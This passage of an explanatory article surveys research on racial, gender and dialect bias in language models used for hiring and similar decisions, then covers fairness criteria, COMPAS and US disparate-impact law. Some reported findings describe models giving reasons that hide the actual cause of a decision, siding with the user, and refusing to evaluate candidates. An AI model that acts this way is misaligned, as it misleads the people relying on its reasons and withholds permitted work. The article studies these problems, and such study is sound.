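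Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer seemed to help at first. With Meta's description, it brought the racial gap in the commercial models down to 4 points or less. But when the prompt also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%, the gap returned to between 5 and 8 points, again in favour of Black candidates. (Both tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under the strict limit.)

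Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was causing the bias, but when they removed it, the bias stayed about the same size. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction. Part of the explanation may be that the simple test was too lenient to reveal a preference. The open-weight models accepted between 81% and 96% of candidates in that test, and a slight bias towards "yes" changes few decisions when most are already "yes". Mistral and Gemma-3 12B, which became much more selective once the prompt described a company, also developed the largest gaps. But leniency can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o accepted about three quarters of candidates in the simple test and its racial gap was still only about 1 point.

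The researchers searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a justification mentioned race or gender. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 CVs, the decision changed with the name, and Claude never acknowledged why in its reasoning. In one pair, it accepted "Tamika Williams", saying that her government and military experience was transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", whose CV was otherwise identical, partly on the grounds that his experience was mainly in government and the military. A manager who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to object to it.

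Removing names from CVs doesn't necessarily remove cues to race. In another test, the researchers used anonymous CVs and added one line listing membership in a college's alumni technology network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, were used to signal a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory a White one. Four open-weight models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges, by up to 7.6 points on average, despite the anti-bias instructions. A college can also suggest prestige or a subject focus, so this result alone doesn't prove that race was the reason.

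### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information about race and gender while the model was working. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Earlier research had found that some concepts correspond to directions in the space of these lists: moving an activation along the direction makes the concept more or less present. If race has such a direction, one can set every candidate to the same point on it. The method has four steps, which the researchers applied separately to race and gender at each layer:

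1. Run the model on Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios. Average its activations for the inputs about White people to get a vector r₁, and for the inputs about Black people to get r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each entry by its standard deviation, so that entries that always vary widely don't dominate, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the race direction, u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u).
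4. When the model reads a new CV, replace each activation v with v − (v·u − b)u.

The quantity v·u measures how far an activation lies along the race direction. If the White average were at 4 and the Black average at 2, the midpoint would be 3. An activation at 3.8 would move to 3, and the rest of it would stay the same. The researchers made this change at every token and every layer. They had first tried setting the value to zero, but the two Gemma-3 models then stopped giving valid answers.

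The edit worked much better than the instructions. With Meta's description, Mistral's average racial gap fell from nearly 12 points to less than 1. Across all models and settings, the average gap was below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The directions worked on real CVs even though they came from invented scenarios. They also reduced the gaps produced by college names to about 2 points or less, which is the best evidence that the models had been inferring race from the colleges.

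These averages hide some variation, because each is a mean over the four instructions and gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Mistral's small average, for instance, combines a gap of 3.2 points favouring White candidates under one instruction with gaps of up to 1.8 points favouring Black candidates under others. The largest gap under a single instruction was 5.4 points in favour of women, in Gemma-3 12B.

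The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. In the simple test, average acceptance moved by at most 1.8 points. With Meta's description, however, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that does not seem enough to explain Gemma's increase. Gemma had favoured Black candidates before the edit, yet under all four instructions it accepted White candidates afterwards at a higher rate than it had accepted Black candidates before. Closing the gap would not by itself have raised both groups above the favoured group's original rate, so the edit must have affected something else that mattered to the decision.

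The models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points, and Gemma-3 12B again had the largest loss. The method also requires access to the activations, which a company that uses a commercial model over the internet does not have. The researchers tested only two racial groups and two genders, so other characteristics would need their own directions.

### Comparing the answers with blinded ones

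A gap between groups shows that group membership affects the answers on average. Christian and Mazor used a more demanding measure, the distance between each answer and the one the model gives when it has no information about the person's race or gender.

They started from Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios, discarded five and rewrote the rest so that only the demographic words and the grammar around them could vary. They combined the remaining 65 scenarios with two genders and four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) to make 520 prompts. For each scenario they also wrote a blinded version that omitted race and gender and used "they". They tested GPT-4.1 and a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B.

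They measured how strongly a model preferred "yes" over "no" as the logarithm of the odds, in units called logits. A score of 0 means that both answers are equally likely, and a score of 3.85 means a 98% chance of "yes". They measured bias as the average absolute difference between the scores for the full prompt and the blinded one.

| What the prompt added | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
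| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted copy, with a request to consider only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. The most direct request for the blinded answer moved them furthest. Even when the conversation contained the redacted scenario word for word (last row), the answers were further from the blinded ones than with no instruction.

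By the usual measure, however, the instructions mostly helped. Without them, both models favoured Black people and Qwen also favoured women. Under the first three instructions, these differences mostly shrank, though both models still favoured Black people. Qwen's preference for women grew slightly when the prompt told it to ignore gender or asked what it would have decided without knowing it. In the condition with the redacted copy, neither race nor gender had a statistically significant average effect.

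The differences between groups can shrink while the answers get worse. Suppose that a model's blinded answer is 0, and that with race included it scores a Black applicant at +1 and a white applicant at −1. The gap is 2 and the average distance from the blinded answer is 1. If an instruction moves both scores to +5, the gap disappears but the average distance rises to 5. Something like this happened in the experiment. All three instructions made Qwen more inclined to say "yes" than it was when blinded, and the instruction to ignore race and gender did the same to GPT-4.1.

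Errors can also cancel across scenarios. If a model favours men by 2 logits for a scholarship and women by 2 logits for a loan, its average gender gap is 0, although gender affected both answers. Instructions sometimes reversed a bias within a single scenario. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 originally favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits, but it favoured female applicants by 1.95 when the prompt asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender. Qwen originally favoured female applicants by 0.22 logits, but it favoured male applicants by 1.19 after an instruction not to discriminate.

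Which measure matters more depends on the decision. If an employer has ten posts to fill, raising every applicant's score equally is harmless because the ranking stays the same. The same shift would cause a lender that decides each application separately to make more loans than it intended. Errors that cancel out are a problem in both cases, because a man who loses a loan through one error is not helped when another error wins a different man a scholarship.

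The distances also make the effect sound larger than it is. Moving from a 99% to a 99.99% chance of "yes" covers 4.6 logits but would hardly ever change a decision. Some of the distance may come from the wording of the instruction, since language models react to changes in wording that have nothing to do with race or gender. The reversals are harder to dismiss because they concern differences between people described in otherwise identical prompts.

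### Asking a blinded copy

Unlike a person, a language model can get the decision it would have made without a piece of information. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model, without the earlier conversation. The original model can leave race and gender out of the prompt and get the copy's decision.

When the models could choose whether to use the tool, they did so only some of the time. Told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. Asked what they would have decided without knowing the person's race or gender, Qwen used it in 8% and GPT-4.1 in 35%. They hardly ever used it when told not to discriminate. Their redactions were also incomplete. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of its calls when told to ignore these traits and in 18% when asked what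 it would have decided without knowing them. Qwen left gendered pronouns in most of its calls.

The researchers therefore tested the second half of the process separately, by giving the models a conversation in which the copy had already answered a correctly redacted prompt. Both models overwhelmingly adopted the copy's answer. Their responses were closer to the blinded ones than with any other method or with no instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

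This success depended on redactions that the researchers supplied. An organisation that can redact reliably might as well do so before the model sees the text, which would take less computation than running the model twice. The tool is more useful when the information is already in the conversation. Either way, the copy still receives whatever the redaction leaves in, so a mention of Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, would still suggest a person's race and gender.

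Christian and Mazor ran a similar experiment on 60 disputes between two people, one of whom was the user. Qwen and GPT-4.1 normally sided with the user. They usually adopted a blinded copy's verdict, but did so more often when it favoured the user. An instruction not to favour the user barely changed Qwen's behaviour and made GPT-4.1 side against the user by an average of 5.94 logits. As with the scholarship, the instruction specified which influence to correct for but not how large it was.

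### Dialect and writing style

The tests so far mostly identified people by names, pronouns or explicit labels. Models can also respond to how someone writes, and an instruction about race may not affect that response. *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested models on text with the same meaning in African American English and Standard American English, without mentioning the writer's race. The models assigned speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and judged them more harshly in criminal cases. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), an overview of this research, reports that fairness instructions in that study hid the bias only at the surface. It also cites Bai and colleagues (2025), who found that models that pass explicit bias tests still show stereotypes when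 comparing two candidates.

Explicit and covert bias can even point in opposite directions. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, models favoured candidates whose names suggested they were Black, whereas Hofmann and colleagues found a bias against people who wrote in a Black dialect. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show that one model has both biases. Still, their findings illustrate a problem with a general instruction not to discriminate by race, which leaves the model to infer which way its answers are biased.

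In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies for dialect bias. They wrote 15 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair in African American English and the other in standard English, and gave three models tasks such as describing the writer, suggesting a job and judging trustworthiness. Without any remedy, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "janitor" over "software engineer" for 14 of the 15 African American English sentences and 8 of the 15 standard ones. Another language model scored every response for bias from 1 to 10. The table shows how much higher the score was for responses about speakers of African American English.

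| Method | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 2.03 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Role of an unbiased analyst | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Step-by-step check for bias | 0.68 | 1.95 | 0.30 |
| Separate critic and reviser | 0.38 | 0.51 | −0.04 |

The instructions helped Claude. Telling it to act as an unbiased linguistic analyst and judge only the content removed two thirds of the difference. Claude stopped calling speakers of African American English lazy, dirty or stupid, and chose "software engineer" for 6 of them instead of 1. The step-by-step check for bias worked about as well, partly because Claude began to refuse some of the tasks. Both instructions made Llama more biased. With the check, it trusted 14 of the 15 writers of standard English with an important task, up from 11, and 2 of the 15 writers of African American English, down from 7.

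The most consistent method used the model three times, to answer, to criticise the answer for unsupported assumptions, and to revise it. This at least gives the model a specific sentence to correct. But the test used only 15 pairs and a language model as the judge, so small differences in the table mean little. The evidence that Llama got worse is more convincing because the change also appears in the plain counts of whom it trusted.

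Bias in marking looks similar. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer with grammatical errors, in informal language or in non-native phrasing, trying to keep the content the same. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked all the versions out of 10, with instructions in the prompt not to deduct marks for grammar, style or non-standard English.

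Llama still took 1.90 points off essays for informal language, 1.35 for non-native phrasing and 0.60 for grammatical errors. Qwen took off 1.20, 0.90 and 0.30 for the same features. Marks for mathematics and programming hardly changed, presumably because a correct equation is easy to recognise however the student introduces it. The study shows that a large penalty can remain despite a clear instruction, but the researchers never ran the test without the instruction, so we can't tell whether it reduced the penalty.

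### Hiring audits in 2026

Hoffstedde and colleagues ran the test both with and without an instruction. They converted 60 American CVs into the standard Japanese format and presented each one under 12 male and 12 female Japanese names, for jobs in finance and healthcare. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Women scored an average of 0.16 points higher than men with the same CV. The difference is small but could matter where many applicants have similar scores.

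The instruction told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name. The difference fell to 0.14 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. It shrank slightly in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 and grew slightly in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers tried only one wording, and Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that another might have worked better with some models and worse with others.

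Replacing the name with a placeholder removed almost the whole difference, because the male and female versions of each prompt were then identical. With the placeholder, GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the candidates, so the researchers had to leave the model out of that comparison.

The direction of a gender bias can depend on the question. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested older models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On average, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, and they generally rated women as better qualified. Yet most of them offered women less pay. Adding a line about diversity, equity, inclusion and fair evaluation did not consistently reduce either bias. Asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, another case of an instruction changing the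 general level of the answers.

An instruction that favours women might reduce the pay gap but widen the hiring gap. The same researchers found that, with one of their two anti-bias prompts, Llama 2 13B was up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man. Someone who checked only the salaries could miss the hiring gap.

Keita and colleagues studied pay in more detail, again with older models. They added names, pronouns and other details to 2,484 CVs to suggest one of two genders and one of six ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert trained in ethics or fairness. Every model gave male versions higher average estimates in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The expert role reduced the gap in some models and increased it in others. The study did not directly test an anti-bias instruction, because the expert also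 had more experience and used a more structured method.

Part of the gap came from the wording of the CVs. For example, male versions called the candidate "decisive" and female versions "empathetic". In a smaller experiment with four models, Keita and colleagues separated the effect of these descriptions from that of the name, title and pronouns. A male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three models in the ordinary recruiter role, but in only one in the senior expert role. Stereotypically male descriptions raised it in all four models in both roles. An instruction to ignore gender doesn't make clear how to treat the word "decisive", which might be a fact about the candidate or just the way people tend to write about men.

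Instructions have had some success with other characteristics. Glazko and colleagues (2024), cited by Keita and colleagues, found that GPT-4 ranked a CV lower when it included awards related to disability, and that a version of the model with added principles of diversity and inclusion showed less of this bias. None of the models in these studies is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the gaps may differ in size in current systems.

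Matched CVs make bias easy to identify, but real applicants usually have different qualifications. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs. The researchers removed names and contact details from the CVs and told the models in capital letters not to judge anyone by protected attributes. GPT-4o gave above-threshold scores to 77% of Asian candidates and 59% of Native American candidates, the highest and lowest rates among the racial groups. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rates for these two groups were 66% and 46%. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a competing hiring model, and they concluded that their own product was fairer. Because the candidates had different careers, the data cannot show how much of the difference was bias. The researchers also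 did not run the models without the instruction, so they could not measure its effect.

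## Which fairness criterion to impose

A developer who controls a model's training still has to choose which fairness criterion to impose, because meeting all of them is usually impossible. When two groups have different shares of positive labels, the criteria contradict one another arithmetically, whatever the training method.

### Why the criteria conflict

A group's base rate, p, is the share of its members with positive labels. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the base rate relates the false positive rate (FPR) to precision and the false negative rate (FNR). Precision is the share of accepted people who have a positive label. The FNR is the share of people with a positive label whom the classifier rejects, which is 1 minus the true positive rate.

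In a group of N people, pN have positive labels, and the classifier accepts a fraction 1 − FNR of them:

true positives = N × p × (1 − FNR)

If precision is 0.8, every 80 true positives come with 20 false ones. In general, each true positive comes with (1 − precision)/precision false positives. Multiplying by this ratio gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the N(1 − p) people with negative labels gives the false positive rate:

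FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, with base rates of 50% and 30%. Its classifier has a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 for both groups.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with positive labels | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, accepted | 400 | 240 |
| People with negative labels | 500 | 700 |
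| Of these, accepted | 100 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.086 |

An unsuitable applicant from the first group is more than twice as likely to get a job as one from the second, with false positive rates of 0.20 and 0.086. The employer can remove this difference only by giving up something else. If precision stays at 0.8, lowering the first group's rate to 0.086 means rejecting 66% of its suitable applicants. Raising the second group's rate to 0.20 is impossible at that precision, because even accepting all 300 of its suitable applicants would mean accepting only 75 unsuitable ones, a rate of 0.107.

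Alternatively, the employer could let precision differ between the groups. Accepting 240 suitable and 140 unsuitable applicants from the second group satisfies equalised odds, but only 63% of the people it hires from that group are suitable, compared with 80% from the other. A manager who noticed this would have a reason to trust new hires from the second group less.

The conflict shrinks as the base rates approach each other. With base rates of 50% and 48%, the false positive rates would be 0.20 and 0.185, a difference few people would worry about. The conflict disappears if precision is 1, since there are then no false positives.

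Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions. The scores must be calibrated in each group, in the stricter sense of the term. People with positive labels must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people with negative labels. A scoring system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

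A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of people with positive labels and y the average score of people with negative ones, both the same in each group. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which rearranges to y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

For a base rate of 50% this gives y = 1 − x, and for 30% it gives y = 3/7 × (1 − x). Both equations hold only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

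Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can nearly meet all three conditions only if one of the two exceptions nearly holds. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the algorithm with a panel of human judges would not help.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds when base rates differ between groups. If a classifier accepts 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones in both groups, it accepts 50% of a group with a base rate of 50% but 38% of a group with a base rate of 30%. It could satisfy both criteria only by accepting suitable and unsuitable applicants at the same rate, which would make it useless.

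### The COMPAS dispute

These results came out of a public argument about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants, and among those who did, it had rated Black defendants as low-risk about half as often.

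Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool had equal precision, meaning that defendants rated high-risk had about the same chance of reoffending whatever their race. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were calibrated.

Chouldechova re-examined the data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants and found that both sides' factual claims were correct. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. In this literature the "positive" outcome is reoffending, so a false positive is someone wrongly rated as high-risk. With those base rates, the identity implies that if precision and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for Black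 defendants.

Some of the gap reflects other differences between the defendants. Among those who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge. Equalising the false positive rates while keeping precision equal would have meant giving a low-risk rating to about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

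All these figures are calculated as if the recorded outcomes were true. The records cover only people who were caught, and Chouldechova notes that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the official statistics of the time. If police catch offenders from one group more often, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and so does part of the conflict between the criteria.

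### Whether to trust the records

The theorems show that a developer has to choose a criterion, but not which one. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), by Friedler and colleagues, argues that the choice depends on a belief about the data. Anyone who uses records as a proxy for the qualities a decision should depend on has to assume something about how the two are related.

One assumption, called "what you see is what you get", is that the records match people's real qualities except for a small distortion. Anyone who believes this should treat people with similar records alike and accept whatever differences between groups result. According to the survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), fairness between groups then requires only that no one is directly discriminated against.

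The other assumption, "we are all equal", is that the groups are alike in the qualities that matter, so a gap between them in the records is a sign that something distorted the records. Demographic parity is the natural criterion for someone who believes this, because it removes a gap that should not exist.

An employer who trusts the managers in the hiring example will think it fair to hire fewer people from B, while one who believes the groups are alike will conclude that the managers misjudged B's applicants. The files are consistent with either belief, so only evidence from someone other than the managers could show which is right.

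Friedler and colleagues describe these as extremes, and a gap will often be partly real and partly an error in the data. A gap can also be entirely real and still unjust, for example if one group had worse schools. Someone who trusts the records completely might then still want equal hiring rates, because they think the employer should not pass the disadvantage on. That is a moral view about who should bear the burden of past injustice, and a developer should not present it as a correction of faulty data.

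### The case for each criterion

The main advantage of demographic parity is that it does not use the label, which may be biased. Chouldechova considers the criterion well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. The main weakness of demographic parity is that even a perfectly accurate classifier violates it when the base rates really differ.

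Equal opportunity protects the people with the clearest grounds for complaint, those who deserved a favourable decision and did not get one. A perfect classifier satisfies it, so it never penalises an organisation for predicting better. Hardt and colleagues argue that it also moves the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker. If a lender's data is bad at identifying reliable borrowers in one group, the lender has to make worse loans until it finds better data, so it has an incentive to find that data.

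Equalised odds makes more sense when both kinds of error do serious harm. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which every defendant rated high-risk gets the maximum sentence and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is then

(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates)

If the minimum sentence is no prison and the maximum is 12 months, a difference of 0.2 in the false positive rates means that non-reoffenders in one group get sentences 2.4 months longer on average than non-reoffenders in the other, even if the scores are calibrated.

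Calibration matters most to the person acting on the score. A doctor who reads that a patient has a 10% risk of a heart attack needs about 10% of patients of that sex and race with that score to have one. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score means different things in different groups, decision-makers have an incentive to consider group membership when interpreting it, which the developer presumably wanted to avoid.

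A rejected applicant is most likely to ask whether the decision would have been different had they been of another race or sex. Counterfactual fairness addresses this question. The other criteria are about averages and cannot be used to answer it. But the answer depends on the causal model, so people who disagree about the causes will disagree about whether a decision was fair.

A lender with reliable repayment records therefore has good reason to care about calibration and equal opportunity. An employer with unreliable performance ratings has more reason to look at acceptance rates, at least until it finds a better measure.

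### Objections to imposing any of them

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that none of the usual criteria makes a good target. It recommends that the developer estimate each person's risk or merit as accurately as possible and then apply the same threshold to everyone.

Their main objection to equal error rates is what statisticians call infra-marginality. Error rates depend on how close a group's members are to the threshold, as well as on how the decision-maker treats them. Suppose a test works as in the hiring example, so that 80% of passers and 20% of failers are suitable in every group, and the labels are all correct. Half of one group passes, but only 100 of the 600 people in another group do. The second group has 80 suitable passers and 100 suitable failers, so its base rate is 30%.

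An employer who accepts everyone who passes treats both groups the same way, but accepts 80% of the suitable applicants in the first group and only 44% (80 of 180) in the second. To raise the second group's rate to 80%, the employer would have to accept 320 of its 500 applicants who failed, 256 of whom are unsuitable, while still rejecting applicants from the first group who failed and are just as likely to be suitable. The employer could instead reject some of the first group's applicants who passed, each of whom has an 80% chance of being suitable. Either way, the employer would treat people who are equally likely to be suitable differently because of their group.

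*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, applies the argument to bail. The rules that best protect public safety while satisfying several common fairness criteria use a different risk threshold for each race, so they detain some defendants who are less dangerous than others they release.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also object to leaving out protected attributes. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a score that ignores sex exaggerates women's risk. They consider calibration insufficient too, because a lender can discriminate with calibrated scores. If it scores everyone by the average repayment rate of their neighbourhood and ignores their own finances, the scores are accurate on average, but reliable borrowers in poor neighbourhoods cannot get loans.

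The case for a single threshold depends on how accurate the scores are. In the hiring example, a single threshold of one half rejects all of B's passers, most of whom are suitable. Corbett-Davies and Goel recognise the problem of biased labels and would rather fix the labels than impose a criterion. That is surely right when a better label exists, as it did for the hospital algorithm, but the employer has no better label.

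The test in the example misses 56% of the suitable people in the second group but only 20% in the first. A defender of equal opportunity would say that the employer should look for another way to assess the second group, such as a trial day at work, and that the criterion gives the employer a reason to pay for one. Corbett-Davies and Goel could reply that better information also improves decisions made with a single threshold. That is true, but until someone collects that information, the test's failures mostly harm suitable applicants in the second group.

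Finally, using a single threshold assumes that a mistake is equally harmful whoever it affects. A hospital might reasonably think that missing an illness is worse in patients who have no other access to care. It could explicitly give those errors more weight, which would probably be clearer than equalising an error rate and hoping for the same effect. The objection to equal error rates is strong when the labels are reliable and much weaker when they record somebody's opinion.

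### What US law allows

Federal employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a practice that is neutral on its face but harms one group more than another without adequate justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits both on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a company's requirement for a high school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test, because both excluded more Black workers and neither was significantly related to job performance.

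Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and a claim now has three steps. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The disparity in the first step is usually a difference in selection rates, so this step is close to a test of demographic parity. Guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The classifier in the table above accepts 50% of one group and 30% of the other, a ratio of 0.6. An employer using it would have to justify it even though its precision and false negative rates are equal across the groups.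 But a disparity alone does not break the law, and the later steps are about how well the practice predicts performance.

An employer cannot freely adjust results to fix the ratio. The 1991 amendments prohibit changing scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A court would probably treat a hiring model's score as such a test, so group-specific thresholds are a poor choice for American employers. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city had no strong basis in evidence to believe it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

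Using group data only during training is less clearly forbidden. The finished model applies the same formula and cut-off to everyone. The *Ricci* judgment also allows an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Together, these points are probably the best legal argument for training under a fairness constraint. The argument seems stronger when the constraint corrects errors that disproportionately affect one group than when it is designed to equalize hiring rates directly.

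Lenders often don't know which groups their applicants belong to. Federal credit rules generally forbid them to ask about race, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgages are the main exception, because federal law requires lenders to collect some of this information. A lender outside the mortgage market may therefore have to estimate its customers' race from names and addresses before it can measure a gap between racial groups.

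### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to abandon disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, stopped investigating disparate-impact complaints. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a briefing by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, Kalpana Kotagal, criticised the agency's enforcement plan and pointed to the growing use of AI tools that can contain biases. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money.

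On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel published the opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. It concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent, and so push them towards decisions based on race. The opinion would keep disparate impact as a way to detect practices that are likely to involve intentional discrimination.

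Under this reading, employers would only have to show that a practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar selection procedures would count as job-related unless shown otherwise. Applicants would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an alternative would work just as well at no greater cost.

Biased labels would make that last requirement very hard to meet. In the hiring example, if a rejected applicant proposed the correct rule as an alternative to the model that used club membership, the rule would look less effective on the employer's records.

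The opinion also casts doubt on fairness constraints. Under its reasoning, even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance, and a training penalty on the difference in acceptance rates has that purpose. A developer defending such a penalty would have to rely on *Ricci*'s remarks about designing a test in advance.

Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson dispute the opinion in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that Title VII has never required racial proportionality, that the opinion offers no evidence that disparate impact forces employers to discriminate, and that it ignores decades of Supreme Court decisions. The opinion does draw on recent decisions, especially *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Court limited a similar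 kind of liability under the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. A future court might extend that reasoning to employment, but no court has to follow the opinion, and workers can still bring their own lawsuits.

The EEOC has continued in the same direction. It withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action (Law360, *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*) and sent the White House a proposal to rescind its hiring guidelines for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). It also voted to propose ending the reports employers file on the make-up of their workforces (Law360, *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*). Without those reports, fewer people outside a company could check whether its hiring was unequal.

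State and city laws do not depend on federal policy. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for them. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit and publish selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. The city sets no minimum ratio between groups' selection rates, so an employer can publish a large gap and still comply.

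### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case concerns Workday, which sells software that other companies use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that the software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says in his complaint that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success.

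Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024 the federal court in northern California dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary permission for other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age discrimination out of its 2026 opinion because a different statute covers it, so the opinion's argument does not apply to the age claim.

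In June 2026 the court ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that at a hearing the judge called this position "odd" and said it would seem to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states. The court did not decide whether the software discriminates, or which measure of fairness would show that it does.

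### Sensitive data in the EU

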